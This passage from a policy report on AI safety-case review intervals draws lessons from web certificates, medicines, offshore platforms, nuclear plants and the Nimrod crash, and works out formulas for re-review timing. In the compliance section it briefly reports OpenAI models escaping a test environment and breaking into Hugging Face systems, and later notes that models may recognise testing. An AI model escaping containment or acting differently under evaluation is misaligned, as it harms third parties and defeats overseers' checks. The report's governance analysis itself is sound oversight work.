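The objection is therefore a good reason not to rewrite a full report every six months, but companies could still check that often whether the old report holds. The final code mostly allows for this difference. Companies do not have to repeat parts of an assessment that are still appropriate, and an unchanged model can be exempt. Reuse means that a report with a new date can contain old evidence, but readers could spot this if companies dated each test result they reused.

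### Evidence on compliance

The most specific evidence comes from Anthropic's review of its first year under the policy, published in its record of policy changes (Anthropic, 2026). Anthropic reported that it had finished its most recent evaluations three days after the three-month deadline. It said the delay had allowed better testing, and the new policy doubled the interval from three months to six. The three-day delay was trivial at any plausible rate of progress, but doubling the interval mattered much more because every later assessment could be up to three months older before a new one was due.

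Other shortfalls were more serious than the delay. Some evaluations left out basic elicitation techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or choosing the best of several answers. In one area, testers did not design the evaluations to establish the safety buffer the policy called for, because they had no method for predicting it confidently. Anthropic judged that all these failures posed minimal risk. It deserves credit for disclosing them, but it was assessing its own compliance.

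Anthropic's more recent record on timing is better. It published its first two risk reports in late February and mid-August 2026, just under six months apart, and the second met the 30-day limit exactly. It also kept an earlier promise to write a sabotage risk report for every new frontier model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, publishing the one for Opus 4.6 on 10 February. Under its own rule, the next regular report is due by mid-February 2027.

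There is much less public evidence about the EU code, because Model Reports go to the AI Office and outsiders see summaries at most. The first full six-month reporting period under the Commission's enforcement powers ends in February 2027. One early complaint came after OpenAI models escaped a test environment in July 2026 and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Brando Benifei, who helped lead the European Parliament's work on the Act, said the EU had learned of this from "a company blog post", as 高 reports. His complaint does not prove that OpenAI missed a reporting deadline, but it suggests that the AI Office was relying on public announcements shortly before it gained its new powers.

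Outsiders can check whether a report came out on time much more easily than whether its tests were good. Anthropic's policy requires a third-party review roughly every year, but the review covers only procedure, not "substantive outcomes". The reviewer could confirm that a report appeared within six months without judging whether its argument still held. METR's reviews examined the arguments, but Anthropic's current policy requires such a review only if the trust requests one or if a heavily redacted report covers a model past the automated-research threshold.

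## Review and expiry rules in other safety-critical fields

The AI rules now in force let an assessment stand until someone replaces it or finds a fault in it. By contrast, the certificates that verify a website's identity expire on a set date. Other industries with serious hazards mostly use scheduled reviews, at intervals from six months to ten years.

### Web certificates

When someone visits a secure website, the browser checks the site's certificate, a file in which an issuer vouches that whoever runs the server controls the domain name. Each certificate has an end date. After that date, browsers warn visitors away from the site even if nothing else about it has changed, and nobody has to notice the lapse or decide what to do about it.

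In April 2025 the CA/Browser Forum, a voluntary body of certificate issuers and browser makers, voted to cut the maximum lifetime of certificates from 398 days to 47 (*Ballot SC081v3*, 2025). Twenty-five issuers voted for the change, five abstained and none opposed it. Apple, Google, Microsoft and Mozilla also voted in favour. The limit fell to 200 days in March 2026 and will fall to 100 in March 2027 and 47 in March 2029, according to *SC081v3 and the 47‑Day Certificate Era* (2025).

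The ballot's main argument is that a certificate records what was true on the day of issue, and that the record becomes less reliable with age. If a company gives up a domain and someone else buys it, the company could use its old certificate to impersonate the new owner's site until the certificate expires. A shorter lifetime limits this danger even if the issuer never learns of the sale.

A trigger rule already requires issuers to revoke a certificate within 24 hours in certain circumstances. The CA/Browser Forum considers this rule useful but insufficient. Revocation works only if someone discovers the problem, the issuer acts on it, and the visitor's browser detects the revocation. Issuers often miss revocation deadlines even when they know which certificates are affected, and browsers' status checks can be slow or fail. The expiry date is written in the certificate itself, so a browser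 can enforce it without an external status check.

The ballot also limits the age of the evidence behind a new certificate. Issuers may reuse an earlier check of who controls a domain. Under the old limits, that check could be 398 days old when the issuer signed a certificate that lasted another 398 days, so a browser might rely on a check made 796 days earlier. From March 2029, issuers can reuse a check for only 10 days and certificates can last only 47, which reduces the total to 57 days. If the Forum had shortened only the certificate lifetime, the total would still have been 445 days.

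A site owner who renews at the last moment will need about eight certificates a year instead of one, which is practical because software can handle the renewals. Let's Encrypt has issued 90-day certificates since it launched in 2015 and now offers optional 6-day ones, according to its *Certificate Lifetime Rationale and Plans*. It will shorten its default to 64 days in February 2027 and to 45 days a year later. Let's Encrypt says most customers who already renew automatically won't have to change anything.

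The Taiwanese issuer TWCA, which abstained, thought the last step was too drastic. In a statement quoted in AppViewX's *CA/Browser Forum and 47 Days*, it warned that sites that failed to automate might give up encryption. Browsers show a subtle warning for an unencrypted site but a much more alarming one for an expired certificate. Any expiry rule can lead people to give up a document altogether if the penalty for letting it lapse is harsher than the penalty for not having one.

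The Forum acknowledged that it could not foresee every effect of the change, so it announced the steps years ahead and left itself room to alter them. The ballot contains a long argument for shorter lifetimes but no calculation that leads to 47 days.

### Medicines

Companies that sell medicines in the EU have to send regulators periodic safety update reports, which reassess a medicine's benefits and risks using all the evidence gathered so far. On the standard schedule, a company reports every six months until the medicine has been on sale for two years, once a year for the next two years, and every three years after that.

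The early reports come close together because the trials before approval are too small to reveal rare harms. If a side effect affects one patient in 10,000, a trial of 3,000 patients has only a 26% chance of including a case. Once a million people have taken the medicine, doctors can expect about 100 cases. By then, regulators learn little from another six months of sales unless doctors start to use the medicine differently.

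There is some evidence that older medicines raise fewer new safety concerns. Between mid-2008 and mid-2010, companies submitted 70 of these reports on biological medicines approved for the whole EU, and 26 concluded that the official product information had to change. Potential safety concerns appeared in 92% of the reports on newer products and 60% of those on products authorised for more than ten years. The difference supports reviewing medicines less often as they age, although 60% is still high for products that most doctors would consider well understood. Part of the difference may arise because the most dangerous medicines leave the market within ten years.

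The European Medicines Agency's *Periodic safety update reports (PSURs)* describes a legally binding list that sets how often companies must report on a given medicine. The list also sets the data lock point, medicines regulators' term for a coverage date. The agency updates the list every month, but changes take effect only after six months. This is too slow for an emergency, so regulators can also demand a report immediately. A company that reports late breaks the law, but its medicine does not automatically come off sale.

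### Offshore platforms

Operators of oil and gas installations in British waters must thoroughly review their safety cases at least every five years. The five years run from the day the regulator first accepted the case or from the last thorough review, according to *Thorough Reviews*, guidance from Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE). Revising the case because of a material change does not restart the five-year period, because HSE assesses only the parts that deal with the change. This is sensible, since an operator could otherwise put a new date on the whole document by updating one chapter.

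Between reviews, operators must keep the safety case up to date with the installation and how they run it. HSE can also order a thorough review, most likely when it suspects the case no longer matches what is on the platform. HSE's *The Offshore Thorough Review Process And Summaries Inspection Guide* (2019) lists changes its specialists look for, including faster corrosion, more people on board, company mergers and lessons from accidents elsewhere, such as Deepwater Horizon. Reviewers are supposed to question the case's basic assumptions and consult the workforce.

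The safety case lasts as long as the installation, so an operator that reviews it late breaks the law, but the case remains in force. The operator sends HSE a summary within 28 days of finishing the review. HSE acknowledges it and may follow up with an inspection, but it does not assess or formally accept the review, so much depends on the operator's own reviewers. An up-to-date case can also fail if people don't follow it. HSE (2025) lists failure to comply with the operational safety case, "particularly in late life", among its inspection findings.

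HSE's inspection guide shows a weakness of calendar rules. Its review date is June 2022, but the last entry in its history is from May 2021, when HSE changed a logo and fixed a link. HSE may have reviewed the guide on time and found nothing to correct, or it may have missed the review. A reader cannot tell which, because the guide stays in force either way.

### Nuclear plants

Nuclear plants go longest between full reviews, which the International Atomic Energy Agency recommends about every ten years. According to the draft of its *Periodic Safety Review of Nuclear Power Plants*, safety standards and scientific knowledge are likely to change in that time, equipment will age, and small modifications may add up to a larger problem. The staff and the area around the plant may change too. The draft also says that knowledge gained in the previous review could be lost if the gap is longer.

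Ten years between reviews would be far too long without other checks in between. The IAEA describes the ten-yearly reviews as a complement to the "primary means of ensuring safety", which are routine reviews of modifications, incidents and staff competence, along with special reviews after major events. Many operators also keep a living probabilistic safety assessment, a model of how equipment failures and human errors could combine to cause an accident, which engineers update as the plant and the failure data change. The ten-yearly review is meant to catch what piecemeal checks miss, above all the combined effect of many changes that each looked acceptable.

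Some countries prefer to deal with problems and new standards as they arise rather than hold a large review every ten years. The IAEA accepts this if the work is thorough enough to achieve the same result. This approach also spares the operator from making a decade's worth of improvements at once.

A full review can take three years. Under the 2013 version of the IAEA guide *Periodic Safety Review for Nuclear Power Plants*, the operator and the regulator agree on cut-off dates, after which the reviewers do not consider new information. If the cut-off came at the start of a three-year review, the evidence would be 13 years old by the time the next review finished. The routine checks make such a delay tolerable.

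### The loss of Nimrod XV230

On 2 September 2006 a Royal Air Force reconnaissance aircraft, Nimrod XV230, caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in mid-air, and all 14 people on board died. Fuel had escaped and ignited on a very hot pipe in a part of the aircraft that the crew could not reach. The aircraft's safety case was meant to identify this kind of hazard. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official inquiry, called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish" in *The Nimrod Review* (2009).

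The safety case was about a year and a half old when the aircraft was lost, so it would have been in date under the offshore or the nuclear interval. It had taken nearly four years to produce, from April 2001 to March 2005, and cost more than £400,000, according to a passage from the inquiry's report quoted in the London Review of Books. The dangerous features were much older. Manufacturers had fitted the hot duct in about 1969, extended the system in about 1979 and installed permanent refuelling equipment in about 1989. The safety case had therefore been wrong since the day officials signed it, rather than becoming outdated.

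Poor analysis was the main reason the Nimrod safety case failed. According to the Review's executive summary, BAE Systems left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified" after the first two phases of the work. The two groups overlapped, and the hazard that destroyed XV230 was in both. A Ministry of Defence team then rated that hazard "Tolerable". QinetiQ, the independent adviser, signed off BAE's work without reading any of BAE's reports. Haddon-Cave concluded that a competent safety case would have found the danger and prevented the loss.

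Lack of use played a smaller part. Haddon-Cave (2017) recalled in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* that very few people at the Nimrods' home base knew the safety case existed. But the finished document rated the fatal hazard as tolerable, so reading it would not have warned the crews. Involving them in writing it would have helped much more, because they knew how the aircraft was really flown and maintained.

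The Nimrod's age mattered more than the age of its safety case. By the early 2000s the RAF was flying its Nimrods harder, postponing their retirement and having more trouble maintaining them. Haddon-Cave found that military safety cases for old aircraft tended to describe them as designed, ignoring how they had deteriorated since. Many of those involved also assumed that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown successfully for 30 years. *Leadership & Culture, Principles & Professionalism, Simplicity & Safety* (Haddon-Cave, 2013) gives this as an example of an unchecked assumption. Much of that record came from before the permanent refuelling equipment and the heavier flying, so it was weaker evidence about the aircraft of 2006 than it seemed.

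A stricter renewal rule might not have saved XV230. A one-year limit would have required renewing the safety case by March 2006, six months before the fire, but the same people working from the same assumptions would probably have signed it again. A trigger rule would have had a somewhat better chance. In November 2004, while work on the safety case was still under way, a hot-air duct ruptured on another Nimrod. The inquiry thought this should have been a "wake up call", and a duty to reassess related hazards after such an event would have directed attention to the right part of the aircraft.

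Audits can miss this kind of failure too. Haddon-Cave quotes a witness at the earlier inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove rail crash, who complained that auditors followed paper trails and seldom asked whether a safety case was adequate. The yearly outside check of Anthropic's policy has the same limit, because it covers only procedure. Haddon-Cave recommended replacing military safety cases with short "Risk Cases", written in-house with a major role for front-line staff. British military guidance now calls for a new report on each type of aircraft every year, which should cover, among other things, whether crews are using the aircraft in ways its designers did not intend.

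### What the intervals have in common

| Regime | Longest interval | What can force earlier action | What happens if nobody renews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web certificates | 200 days now, 47 from March 2029 | The issuer learns that a certificate is wrong | Browsers warn visitors away |
| Medicines in the EU | 6 months at first, 3 years later | A regulator asks for a report | The company breaks the law, but sales can continue |
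| Offshore installations in Britain | 5 years | A material change, or an order from HSE | The operator breaks the law, but the safety case stays in force |
| Nuclear plants | About 10 years | A modification or a major event | Depends on national law |

These intervals partly reflect how fast the facts change. A domain can change owners in a day, while steel and concrete usually deteriorate over years.

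The amount of work renewal takes matters at least as much. The industry is cutting certificate lifetimes to about an eighth of what they were, although domains are not changing hands eight times as fast. It can do so because software now renews certificates with almost no work. Let's Encrypt chose a 90-day lifetime in 2015, when industry rules still allowed certificates that lasted for years. It certified the same facts as other issuers but had built its service around automatic renewal. A nuclear operator that needs up to three years for a full review could not complete one every year.

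The interval between safety reports on a medicine gets longer as regulators learn from its use. They know little about rare side effects when the first reports are due, but later reports mostly confirm what they have already learned from millions of patients.

A more severe possible accident does not mean a shorter review interval. Nuclear plants have the longest interval of the four fields, ten years, even though a nuclear accident would do far more harm than a fake website. Their operators and regulators respond to the greater danger with deeper reviews and constant checks in between. Adopting the ten-year interval without those checks would mean copying the least protective part of the system.

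Four regimes are too few to establish a general rule, and some of their intervals may reflect habit and negotiation as much as evidence. The regimes are more useful for identifying what should influence an interval than for deciding how long it should be.

### Why experience with AI counts for less

AI models change about as fast as the facts in a certificate, but assessing them takes much more work. METR's longer review of a single section of Anthropic's August report took eleven weeks. A three-year review like those in the nuclear industry would be useless, because the best time horizon would grow about a thousandfold before the review was finished if METR's current doubling time held. Software can rerun tests and compare the number of conversations with the number a filter screened, but it can't yet be trusted to decide whether an assessment's whole argument still holds.

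The largest difference is in operating experience. The millionth patient takes the same medicine as the first, so a long record is good evidence of how the medicine will affect the next patient. AI companies keep replacing their models, and Anthropic released Opus 4.6 within three months of Opus 4.5. If regulators treated each new model as a new medicine, many models would have a successor before their first periodic report was due, and few would still be a company's main product when the schedule relaxed to yearly reports.

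A long safety record is also weaker evidence for an AI model than for a medicine. Users can get far more out of an unchanged model with better prompts and tools, whereas patients cannot make a tablet much more potent by taking it differently. Past patients are a fairly good sample of future ones, but even a million harmless conversations are a poor sample of what a determined attacker will try next, because attackers look for whatever has not yet been blocked.

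If the company behind Heron uses the same filter for Heron 2, some experience carries over, because its staff already know how the filter tends to fail and which settings people forget. That is useful evidence about whether the filter will work, but not much evidence about what Heron 2 could do if the filter failed. The experience also counts only if the filter was running at the time, which it was not on Anthropic's contractor platforms.

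## How to work out a review interval

A developer that cannot rely on a long safety record can choose its review interval by comparing the cost of a review with the harm of going without one, working out how soon growing capability will use up the safety margin, or watching a cheap measurement for signs of change. Each approach leads to a simple rule. The examples below use mostly invented inputs, so how the intervals respond to those inputs matters more than the intervals themselves.

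### Balancing the cost of a review against the cost of age

Suppose a review costs *c*. People make worse decisions as the document ages, so a document *t* months old causes losses of *a* × *t* per month. Over an interval of *τ* months the losses add up to *aτ*²/2, and the developer pays for one review. The total cost per month is:

*c*/*τ* + *aτ*/2

A longer interval reduces the first term and increases the second. The total is lowest when the two are equal, which happens at:

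*τ* = √(2*c*/*a*)

If a review costs $400,000 and monthly losses rise by $50,000 with each month since the last review, the best interval is four months. Reviews and losses then average $100,000 a month each. Reviewing every two months or every eight would raise the monthly total from $200,000 to $250,000, so a moderate error in the interval adds relatively little cost. Because the formula takes a square root, an estimate of *a* that is off by a factor of four puts the interval off by only a factor of two.

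By the same formula, certificate issuers could justify cutting lifetimes to an eighth once automation had cut the cost of renewal to a 64th.

When progress doubles in speed, *a* doubles and the best interval shrinks by 29%. Losses may rise faster than in proportion to a document's age, because a document that is far behind can mislead people about several things at once. If the loss rate is *a* × *t*², the cost per month is *c*/*τ* + *aτ*²/3 and the best interval is the cube root of 3*c*/(2*a*). At double the speed, a three-month-old document is as far behind as a six-month-old one used to be, so losses at any given age quadruple and the best interval shrinks by about 37%.

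The interval does not halve in either case. Reviews cost as much as before, so the cheapest policy is to let each document fall further behind (26% further in the second case) before replacing it. That may be acceptable for routine losses, but it is a poor policy for a danger threshold that the developer must not cross.

Engineers have long used such calculations for equipment that can fail unnoticed. Kamins (1960), in *Determining Checkout Intervals for Systems Subject to Random Failures*, looked for the interval between checks that gave military systems the most readiness for the money. Keller (1974), in *Optimum Checking Schedules for Systems Subject to Random Failure*, defined the best schedule as the one that minimises the cost of checking plus the expected loss from undetected failures.

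The formula above also covers this problem. If a safeguard fails with a small, constant probability *h* each month, and each month of undetected failure costs *w*, a failure goes unnoticed for half an interval on average, so *a* = *h* × *w*. Suppose a filter has a 2% chance of failing each month and an undetected failure costs $1 million a month. The best interval then depends on the price of the check:

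| Check | Cost each time | Best interval |
|---|---|---|
| An automatic test message that should set off the filter | $10 | 1 day |
| A staff member compares total traffic with screened traffic | $1,000 | 10 days |
| A full audit of the filter | $100,000 | 3 months |

These figures treat each check separately and assume it would find any failure. A company that runs the daily test could audit less often, because the audit would only need to find the failures the test misses.

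*An Optimum Inspection Policy for a One-Unit System with Preventive Maintenance* (Adachi and Nishida, 1983) points out that equal intervals are best only if the chance of failure stays constant. In its numerical example, where the chance rises with age, the best plan is to inspect the unit after 12.9% of its average lifetime, again after another 6.9%, and a third time after another 6.0%. At the third inspection, engineers also do maintenance that makes the unit as good as new. For an AI assessment that holds for a year on average, this would mean light checks after 47 days and again 25 days later, then a new assessment 22 days after that. The exact figures depend on the repair and inspection times in the example, but checks should get closer together, rather than further apart as they do for medicines, whenever an argument becomes more likely to fail as it ages. Inability arguments become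 more likely to fail because people keep finding ways to get more out of the model.

### How long the margin lasts

The margin rule puts no price on harm. If capability doubles every *T* months, a safety margin of *m* lasts *T* × log₂(*m*) months. The developer also needs time to assess the model and act on the result. If this lead time is *L* months, the next review must start within:

*T* × log₂(*m*) − *L*

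The months are counted from the date of the evidence because capability has been growing since then. The table uses a margin of 4, or two doublings, and a lead time of three months. Three months is realistic for a review that involves outsiders. METR took about ten weeks to publish its review of Anthropic's February report, and Anthropic then had to decide what to do about it.

| Doubling time | Margin lasts | Next review must start within | Share of the margin's life taken by lead time |
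|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 14 months | 11 months | 21% |
| 3.6 months | 7.2 months | 4.2 months | 42% |
| 2.4 months | 4.8 months | 1.8 months | 63% |

The first doubling time is METR's figure from March 2025, and the second is the current one from Kinniment and colleagues. The third assumes that progress becomes 50% faster. Nobody has measured a speed-up of that size in time horizons, though METR found a larger one in its broader index of Anthropic's models.

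Progress is about three times as fast in the last row as in the first, but the time left before a review must start is only a sixth as long, because the lead time stays the same. Cutting the lead time from three months to one adds two months to the time available in every row, which is an 18% gain at the slowest pace but more than doubles the time at the fastest. Doubling the margin adds one doubling time, which is seven months in the first row and 2.4 in the last. When progress is fast, a developer can gain nearly as much time by preparing its tests and reviewers in advance as by doubling the margin.

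The rule gives a deadline for one review, and repeating the review at the same interval would be a mistake. In the middle row, a developer that waits the full 4.2 months finds that capability has grown 2.2 times. The remaining margin of 1.8 lasts exactly three months, so the developer acts on the new result just as capability reaches the threshold. Unless it has added safeguards by then, it has no time for another review. For machinery, *Dynamic Inspection Planning for Systems with Individually Repairable Components* (2019) recalculates the next interval after every inspection from the current state of the components. An AI developer should do the same after every measurement, and should start reviewing well before the deadline if it wants more than one review before capability reaches the threshold.

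The result can also be zero or negative. With a margin of 1.5 and a doubling time of 3.6 months, the margin lasts 2.1 months, so a three-month review would finish too late even if it started immediately. It should have started almost a month before the testers collected the evidence. The developer then has to stop relying on the inability argument and act as though the model had reached the threshold, by limiting who can use it or which tools it has, or by making a safeguard argument. The developer could also hold back a stronger model or a new tool until the review is done, which stops the part of the growth that the developer controls.

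Maintenance engineers act early because waiting for a failure costs more. *A dependent complex degrading system with non-periodic inspection times* (2024) describes a policy of replacing a system that still works if an inspection finds wear above a preventive limit. In one example, early replacement costs 300 units, while replacement after a failure costs 400, plus 80 for each unit of time the system is down. The difference in cost between acting early and acting late would be far larger for an AI system that could help someone attack an electricity grid.

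### Reviewing when an indicator moves

Under a trigger rule, the developer regularly takes a quick measurement and starts a full review when the result has changed by a set amount. For example, the company behind Heron could give the model a fresh set of practice intrusions each month. Suppose Heron solved half of such tasks at the last full assessment. Its score will vary by chance even if its ability hasn't changed, so the company has to trade off false alarms against missed changes in ability.

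| Monthly test | Score that sets off a review | Chance of a false alarm within a year | Chance that one test detects a true rise from 50% to 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 tasks | 60% | 82% | 57% |
| 40 tasks | 70% | 10% | 13% |
| 160 tasks | 60% | 8% | 53% |

With 40 tasks and a low trigger, the company would almost certainly start an unnecessary review within the year. After a few of these, staff may start to explain alarms away. Raising the trigger avoids most false alarms, but the test then usually misses a real improvement. Using four times as many tasks works better, if the company can afford them. The company should also compare each score with the last full assessment, because many small rises would go unnoticed if it compared each score with the previous month's.

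The lead time limits how high the trigger can be. With a margin of 4, a three-month lead time and a 3.6-month doubling time, the trigger has to fire before capability has grown by a factor of 2.2. A single release can jump past that point. In the jump Cotra describes, one release raised the best time horizon from about 5 hours to about 12, a factor of 2.4. A trigger based on published scores would have fired slightly too late, so a planned release should also be a trigger, with the review finished before the model is released.

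Research on sampling explains why triggers can be worth this trouble. Sun, Polyanskiy and Uysal-Biyikoglu (2017), in *Sampling of the Wiener Process for Remote Estimation over a Channel*, studied an observer who can send only a limited number of samples of a randomly wandering signal to someone who cannot see it. If samples arrive with almost no delay, sending one whenever the signal has moved a set distance gives a third of the mean squared error of sending the same number at fixed intervals. A fixed schedule uses up samples while the signal is barely moving and leaves gaps when it moves quickly.

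Lead time removes much of this advantage. If each sample takes three months to arrive and the observer sends one every six months on average, their formulas give an error only 29% lower than with fixed dates. Under either rule, the receiver doesn't know what the signal does during those three months. The comparison also assumes that the observer can watch the signal constantly and accurately at no cost, which no AI developer can do.

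In structural engineering, triggers may have no advantage over fixed dates. *Optimal adaptive inspection and maintenance planning for deteriorating structural systems* (2021) reports that, for single components, inspecting at regular times and inspecting when the estimated probability of failure passes a limit both cost about as much as the best possible strategy. This probably differs from the wandering signal because structures deteriorate fairly predictably, so the date is a good guide to their condition. AI progress resembles both cases, because the average trend over several releases is steady enough for scheduled reviews to keep up with, but a single release can bring half a year's growth in a day.

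An alarm can also fail to go off. METR warns that it may not have measurements for some time after a model's release and may skip some releases, so a developer that waits for METR's figure could miss a jump in capability. A test may also saturate, or a model may recognise that it is being tested. Some failures, like the gap in Anthropic's contractor filters, have no indicator.

A trigger rule therefore needs a latest review date, which the margin rule can supply. The developer reviews the assessment when the trigger is met or on that date, whichever comes first. The scheduled review should include a search for risks that no indicator covers, since otherwise it would only repeat existing checks.

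### How many reviews a team can finish

Every alarm creates work, and too many reviews can make the available results older. Communications engineers study this problem using "age of information", the time since a receiver's newest data was collected. *Age of Information* (Yates, Sun and colleagues, 2020) surveys the field. A basic result is that age peaks just before a new update arrives, when it equals the interval between updates plus the delivery time. For a safety document, the delivery time is the lead time.

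A team that starts each review as soon as it finishes the last still relies on evidence that is at least 1.5 lead times old on average. With a three-month lead time, the average age is 4.5 months and the peak is six. At the current doubling time, the best time horizon grows by a factor of 2.4 in 4.5 months. A stricter calendar cannot make this team's evidence newer, so the company has to shorten the review or pay for a second team whose reviews overlap with the first's.

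Running one team at full capacity can also make its assessments less current. Yates and colleagues describe a single server that handles updates in order of arrival, with random gaps between arrivals and random handling times. Information is freshest on average when the server is busy only 53% of the time. If it is busier than that, updates become outdated while they wait in the queue. A queue would matter less for a review team that collects its evidence only when it starts work, but a team that receives test results from other departments has this problem. Sun and colleagues similarly prove that, with one channel, it is better to wait for the last sample to arrive before taking a new one.

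When a stronger model appears halfway through a review, finishing the review is usually better than restarting with the new model. Suppose each review takes exactly three months and new models arrive at random, every two and a half months on average. A team that always restarts would finish only 30% of its reviews. By the formula in the survey, its latest finished result would be 8.3 months old on average, compared with 4.5 months for a team that always finishes and then reviews the newest model. Restarting is better when the new model is so much more dangerous that the old model's result would hardly matter to anyone's decisions.

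Irregular review dates are sometimes better than regular ones. *Sampling for Data Freshness Optimization* (2018) proves that, for any penalty that rises with age, the best policy is to wait for a threshold before taking the next sample, and shows that this can do much better than sampling at fixed intervals or back to back. A company whose reviews sometimes take one month and sometimes five therefore has reason to set the next date after each review ends, when it knows how old the evidence has become.

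### Testing the assumptions

**Steady growth.** The margin rule needs a doubling time, and a developer can get very different ones from the same data. When METR (2026) revised its set of tasks in January, the doubling time depended heavily on which models it included:

| Models included | Doubling time | Next review must start within, for a margin of 4 and a 3-month lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 9.9 months |
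| Since 2023 | 131 days | 5.6 months |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 2.9 months |

Before the revision, the estimate for models since 2023 was 165 days. METR attributes the changes in its estimates mainly to the revised tasks and random noise, and partly to new testing software. The two figures also cover slightly different sets of models. Epoch AI also finds a clear acceleration on several measures, apparently starting with the reasoning models of 2024, so the older data probably describe a slower period that has ended. It cautions that work whose results are hard to verify may not have sped up as much. A developer should still use a fast estimate for an inability argument, because leaving people exposed by starting a review too late is worse than wasting some money by starting too early.

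Heron's margin of 8 came from comparing its 5-hour horizon with a 40-hour attack. But a model can sometimes complete tasks much longer than its horizon. On the simplest version of METR's curve, a successor to Heron with a horizon of only 10 hours would have a 20% chance of completing the attack. If that is the highest chance the company will accept, its margin is 2, and at the current doubling time the next review must start within 0.6 months instead of 7.8. The company therefore has to choose the success rate it will accept before it can calculate a margin.

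METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 was 320 minutes, with a 95% interval from 170 to 729. *Joint Optimization of Opportunistic Predictive Maintenance and Multi-location Spare Part Inventories* (2018) offers a way to allow for such uncertainty. It sets the next inspection so that the chance of a failure before then stays below a chosen limit. The table applies this idea to a margin of 4, with METR's level of uncertainty treated as a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. It keeps the doubling time at 3.6 months and the lead time at three months.

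| Accepted chance that the margin runs out before the developer has acted | Next review must start within |
|---|---|
| 50% | 4.2 months |
| 20% | 2.6 months |
| 5% | 1.0 month |
| 1% | Already about a week late |

A review after the 4.2 months given by the simple formula therefore has an even chance of being too late. Uncertainty about the doubling time and the threshold would shorten the other intervals further.

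The improvement needed to close a margin also depends on where the margin lies. Fithian found that difficulty hardly rises between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and tasks that take 30, so a small improvement could close a margin between 5 and 20 minutes. A margin between 5 and 20 hours would take a much larger one. Lewis goes further and argues that no measure of AI capability has steps of equal size. This objection only partly weakens the margin rule, because the rule needs only a date by which models will manage one particular task. But the developer finds that date by extending a trend, and unequal steps would make the date wrong. The developer can test its method by checking whether it would have predicted when recent models passed somewhat easier tasks.

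Some errors make the margin look too small. Naam calculates a 33-fold gap between benchmark horizons and OpenAI's real work. If the same gap applied to attacks on an electricity grid, Heron's margin would last about 18 months longer at the current pace. But his data come from research inside the company, so a developer would need evidence about hacking before adding those months to its margin.

The cost-balance rule still works if the estimated rate of loss is off by a factor of four, but estimates for catastrophes can differ by a factor of a hundred. An error that large changes the interval tenfold, so the four months in the first example could become 12 days or more than three years. Keller also gives a schedule for when nobody knows the probability of failure. It keeps the worst outcome as small as possible, but the company still has to estimate the damage.

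The best interval also depends on whose losses the company counts. Suppose the company pays the full cost of each review but bears only a twenty-fifth of the harm from an old assessment, and the public bears the rest. The best interval for the company is then five times as long as the best interval for everyone, for example 20 months instead of four. A company can therefore apply the formula honestly and still review far too rarely, which is a good reason for a regulator to set the interval or at least see the figures behind it.

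### Which rule suits which claim

A safety case usually contains several kinds of claim, and a single review date for the whole document would be too late for some and needlessly early for others.

| Claim | Most suitable rule | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The model cannot carry out a catastrophic attack | Margin rule, with new models and better elicitation as triggers | The harm may be irreversible, and testers can measure how close the model is |
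| The filter screens all traffic | Cost balance, using automatic checks | Failures are sudden and silent, and a check costs almost nothing |
| The filter withstands determined attackers | Trigger on new jailbreaks, plus red-teaming on fixed dates | Attackers hide their successes, so the company cannot wait for reports |
| Losses from fraud and other routine misuse stay low | Cost balance | Cases are common enough for the company to estimate what they cost |
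| The release adds little to existing danger | Trigger on rivals' releases and access rules | The claim can fail on any day, because of somebody else's decision |
| The assessment covers every important risk | Calendar rule | No indicator can track a risk that nobody has thought of |

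## How expiry rules for AI safety documents could work

An expiry rule can give each claim in a safety case its own expiry date. Developers have no standard to copy. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) found no stable scientific consensus on managing the risks of frontier models, and it left out monitoring and review to keep the survey manageable. Recent proposals supply many of the parts an expiry rule needs. The most detailed is *R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026), a method for deciding whether an AI system may be deployed and stay in use, but nobody has yet tested whether it improves decisions. The status labels, the choice between consequences and the worked example below go beyond these proposals.

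### A date for each claim

*The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence* (Iacono, 2026) examined 40 studies of generative AI published within one year. The newest model in each study was a median of 281 days old at publication. In 35 of the studies, at least one of the model families already had a successor, but only three studies had clearly rerun their tests on a successor. Iacono chose the studies for variety, so these figures don't describe the whole field.

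Iacono concludes that authors should update individual claims rather than whole papers, because claims age at different speeds. A statement that AI cannot do something may be out of date after one model release, while a finding about how far students trust AI may last much longer. Rerunning everything after each release would be expensive and often unnecessary.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to outside audits of AI companies. Auditors would examine governance and safety culture once or twice a year, review training runs and releases as they happen, and use software to monitor settings and model behaviour continuously. Each conclusion would hold only under stated conditions, and a material change would automatically downgrade it until someone reviewed it. The paper says there is no consensus yet on how large a change must be to count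 as material.

Including a date in the claim also helps. Heron's original claim had none. A dated version, such as "In March, with the best tools then available, Heron rarely completed intrusion tasks longer than 5 hours", stays true, and the company can then state separately how long it will rely on that result.

### What the company records

Srivastava's register has more than a dozen entries for each piece of evidence. A shorter version could have five for each claim: the date of the evidence, what the claim depends on, the events that trigger a review, the last day the claim is valid, and its owner.

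The evidence date should be the date of the oldest result essential to the claim. Otherwise, the owner could make an old claim look new by signing it again.

Buhl and colleagues already make scope one of the four parts of a safety case, and a list of dependencies breaks that scope down by claim. Srivastava has the company list the parts of the system that matter to each claim, such as the model, its tools and its permissions, and rate how much each one matters. The rating and the size of a change then determine what happens to the evidence:

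| How much the claim depends on the part | Patch | Minor change | Major change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critically | Review | Retest | Invalid |
| Moderately | No effect | Review | Retest |
| Slightly | No effect | No effect | Review |

In a review, a person confirms that the evidence still holds. If the table calls for a retest, the company may continue as before until a set deadline, but it may not use the old evidence to justify anything new. These defaults are illustrative, but some such scheme is necessary because staff would soon stop taking cancellations seriously if every small change cancelled every claim.

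The scheme depends on each record listing its dependencies fully. If a record lists none, Srivastava requires a retest after any change larger than a patch, which gives owners a reason to list some. But a record that lists the model and omits the agent software would stay valid even if the agent software were replaced. A reviewer should therefore check each list against the kinds of change known to undermine safety cases. Many patches can also add up to a large change. Srivastava lets each organisation set its own limit, and a simple one would be to rerun the test after every tenth patch.

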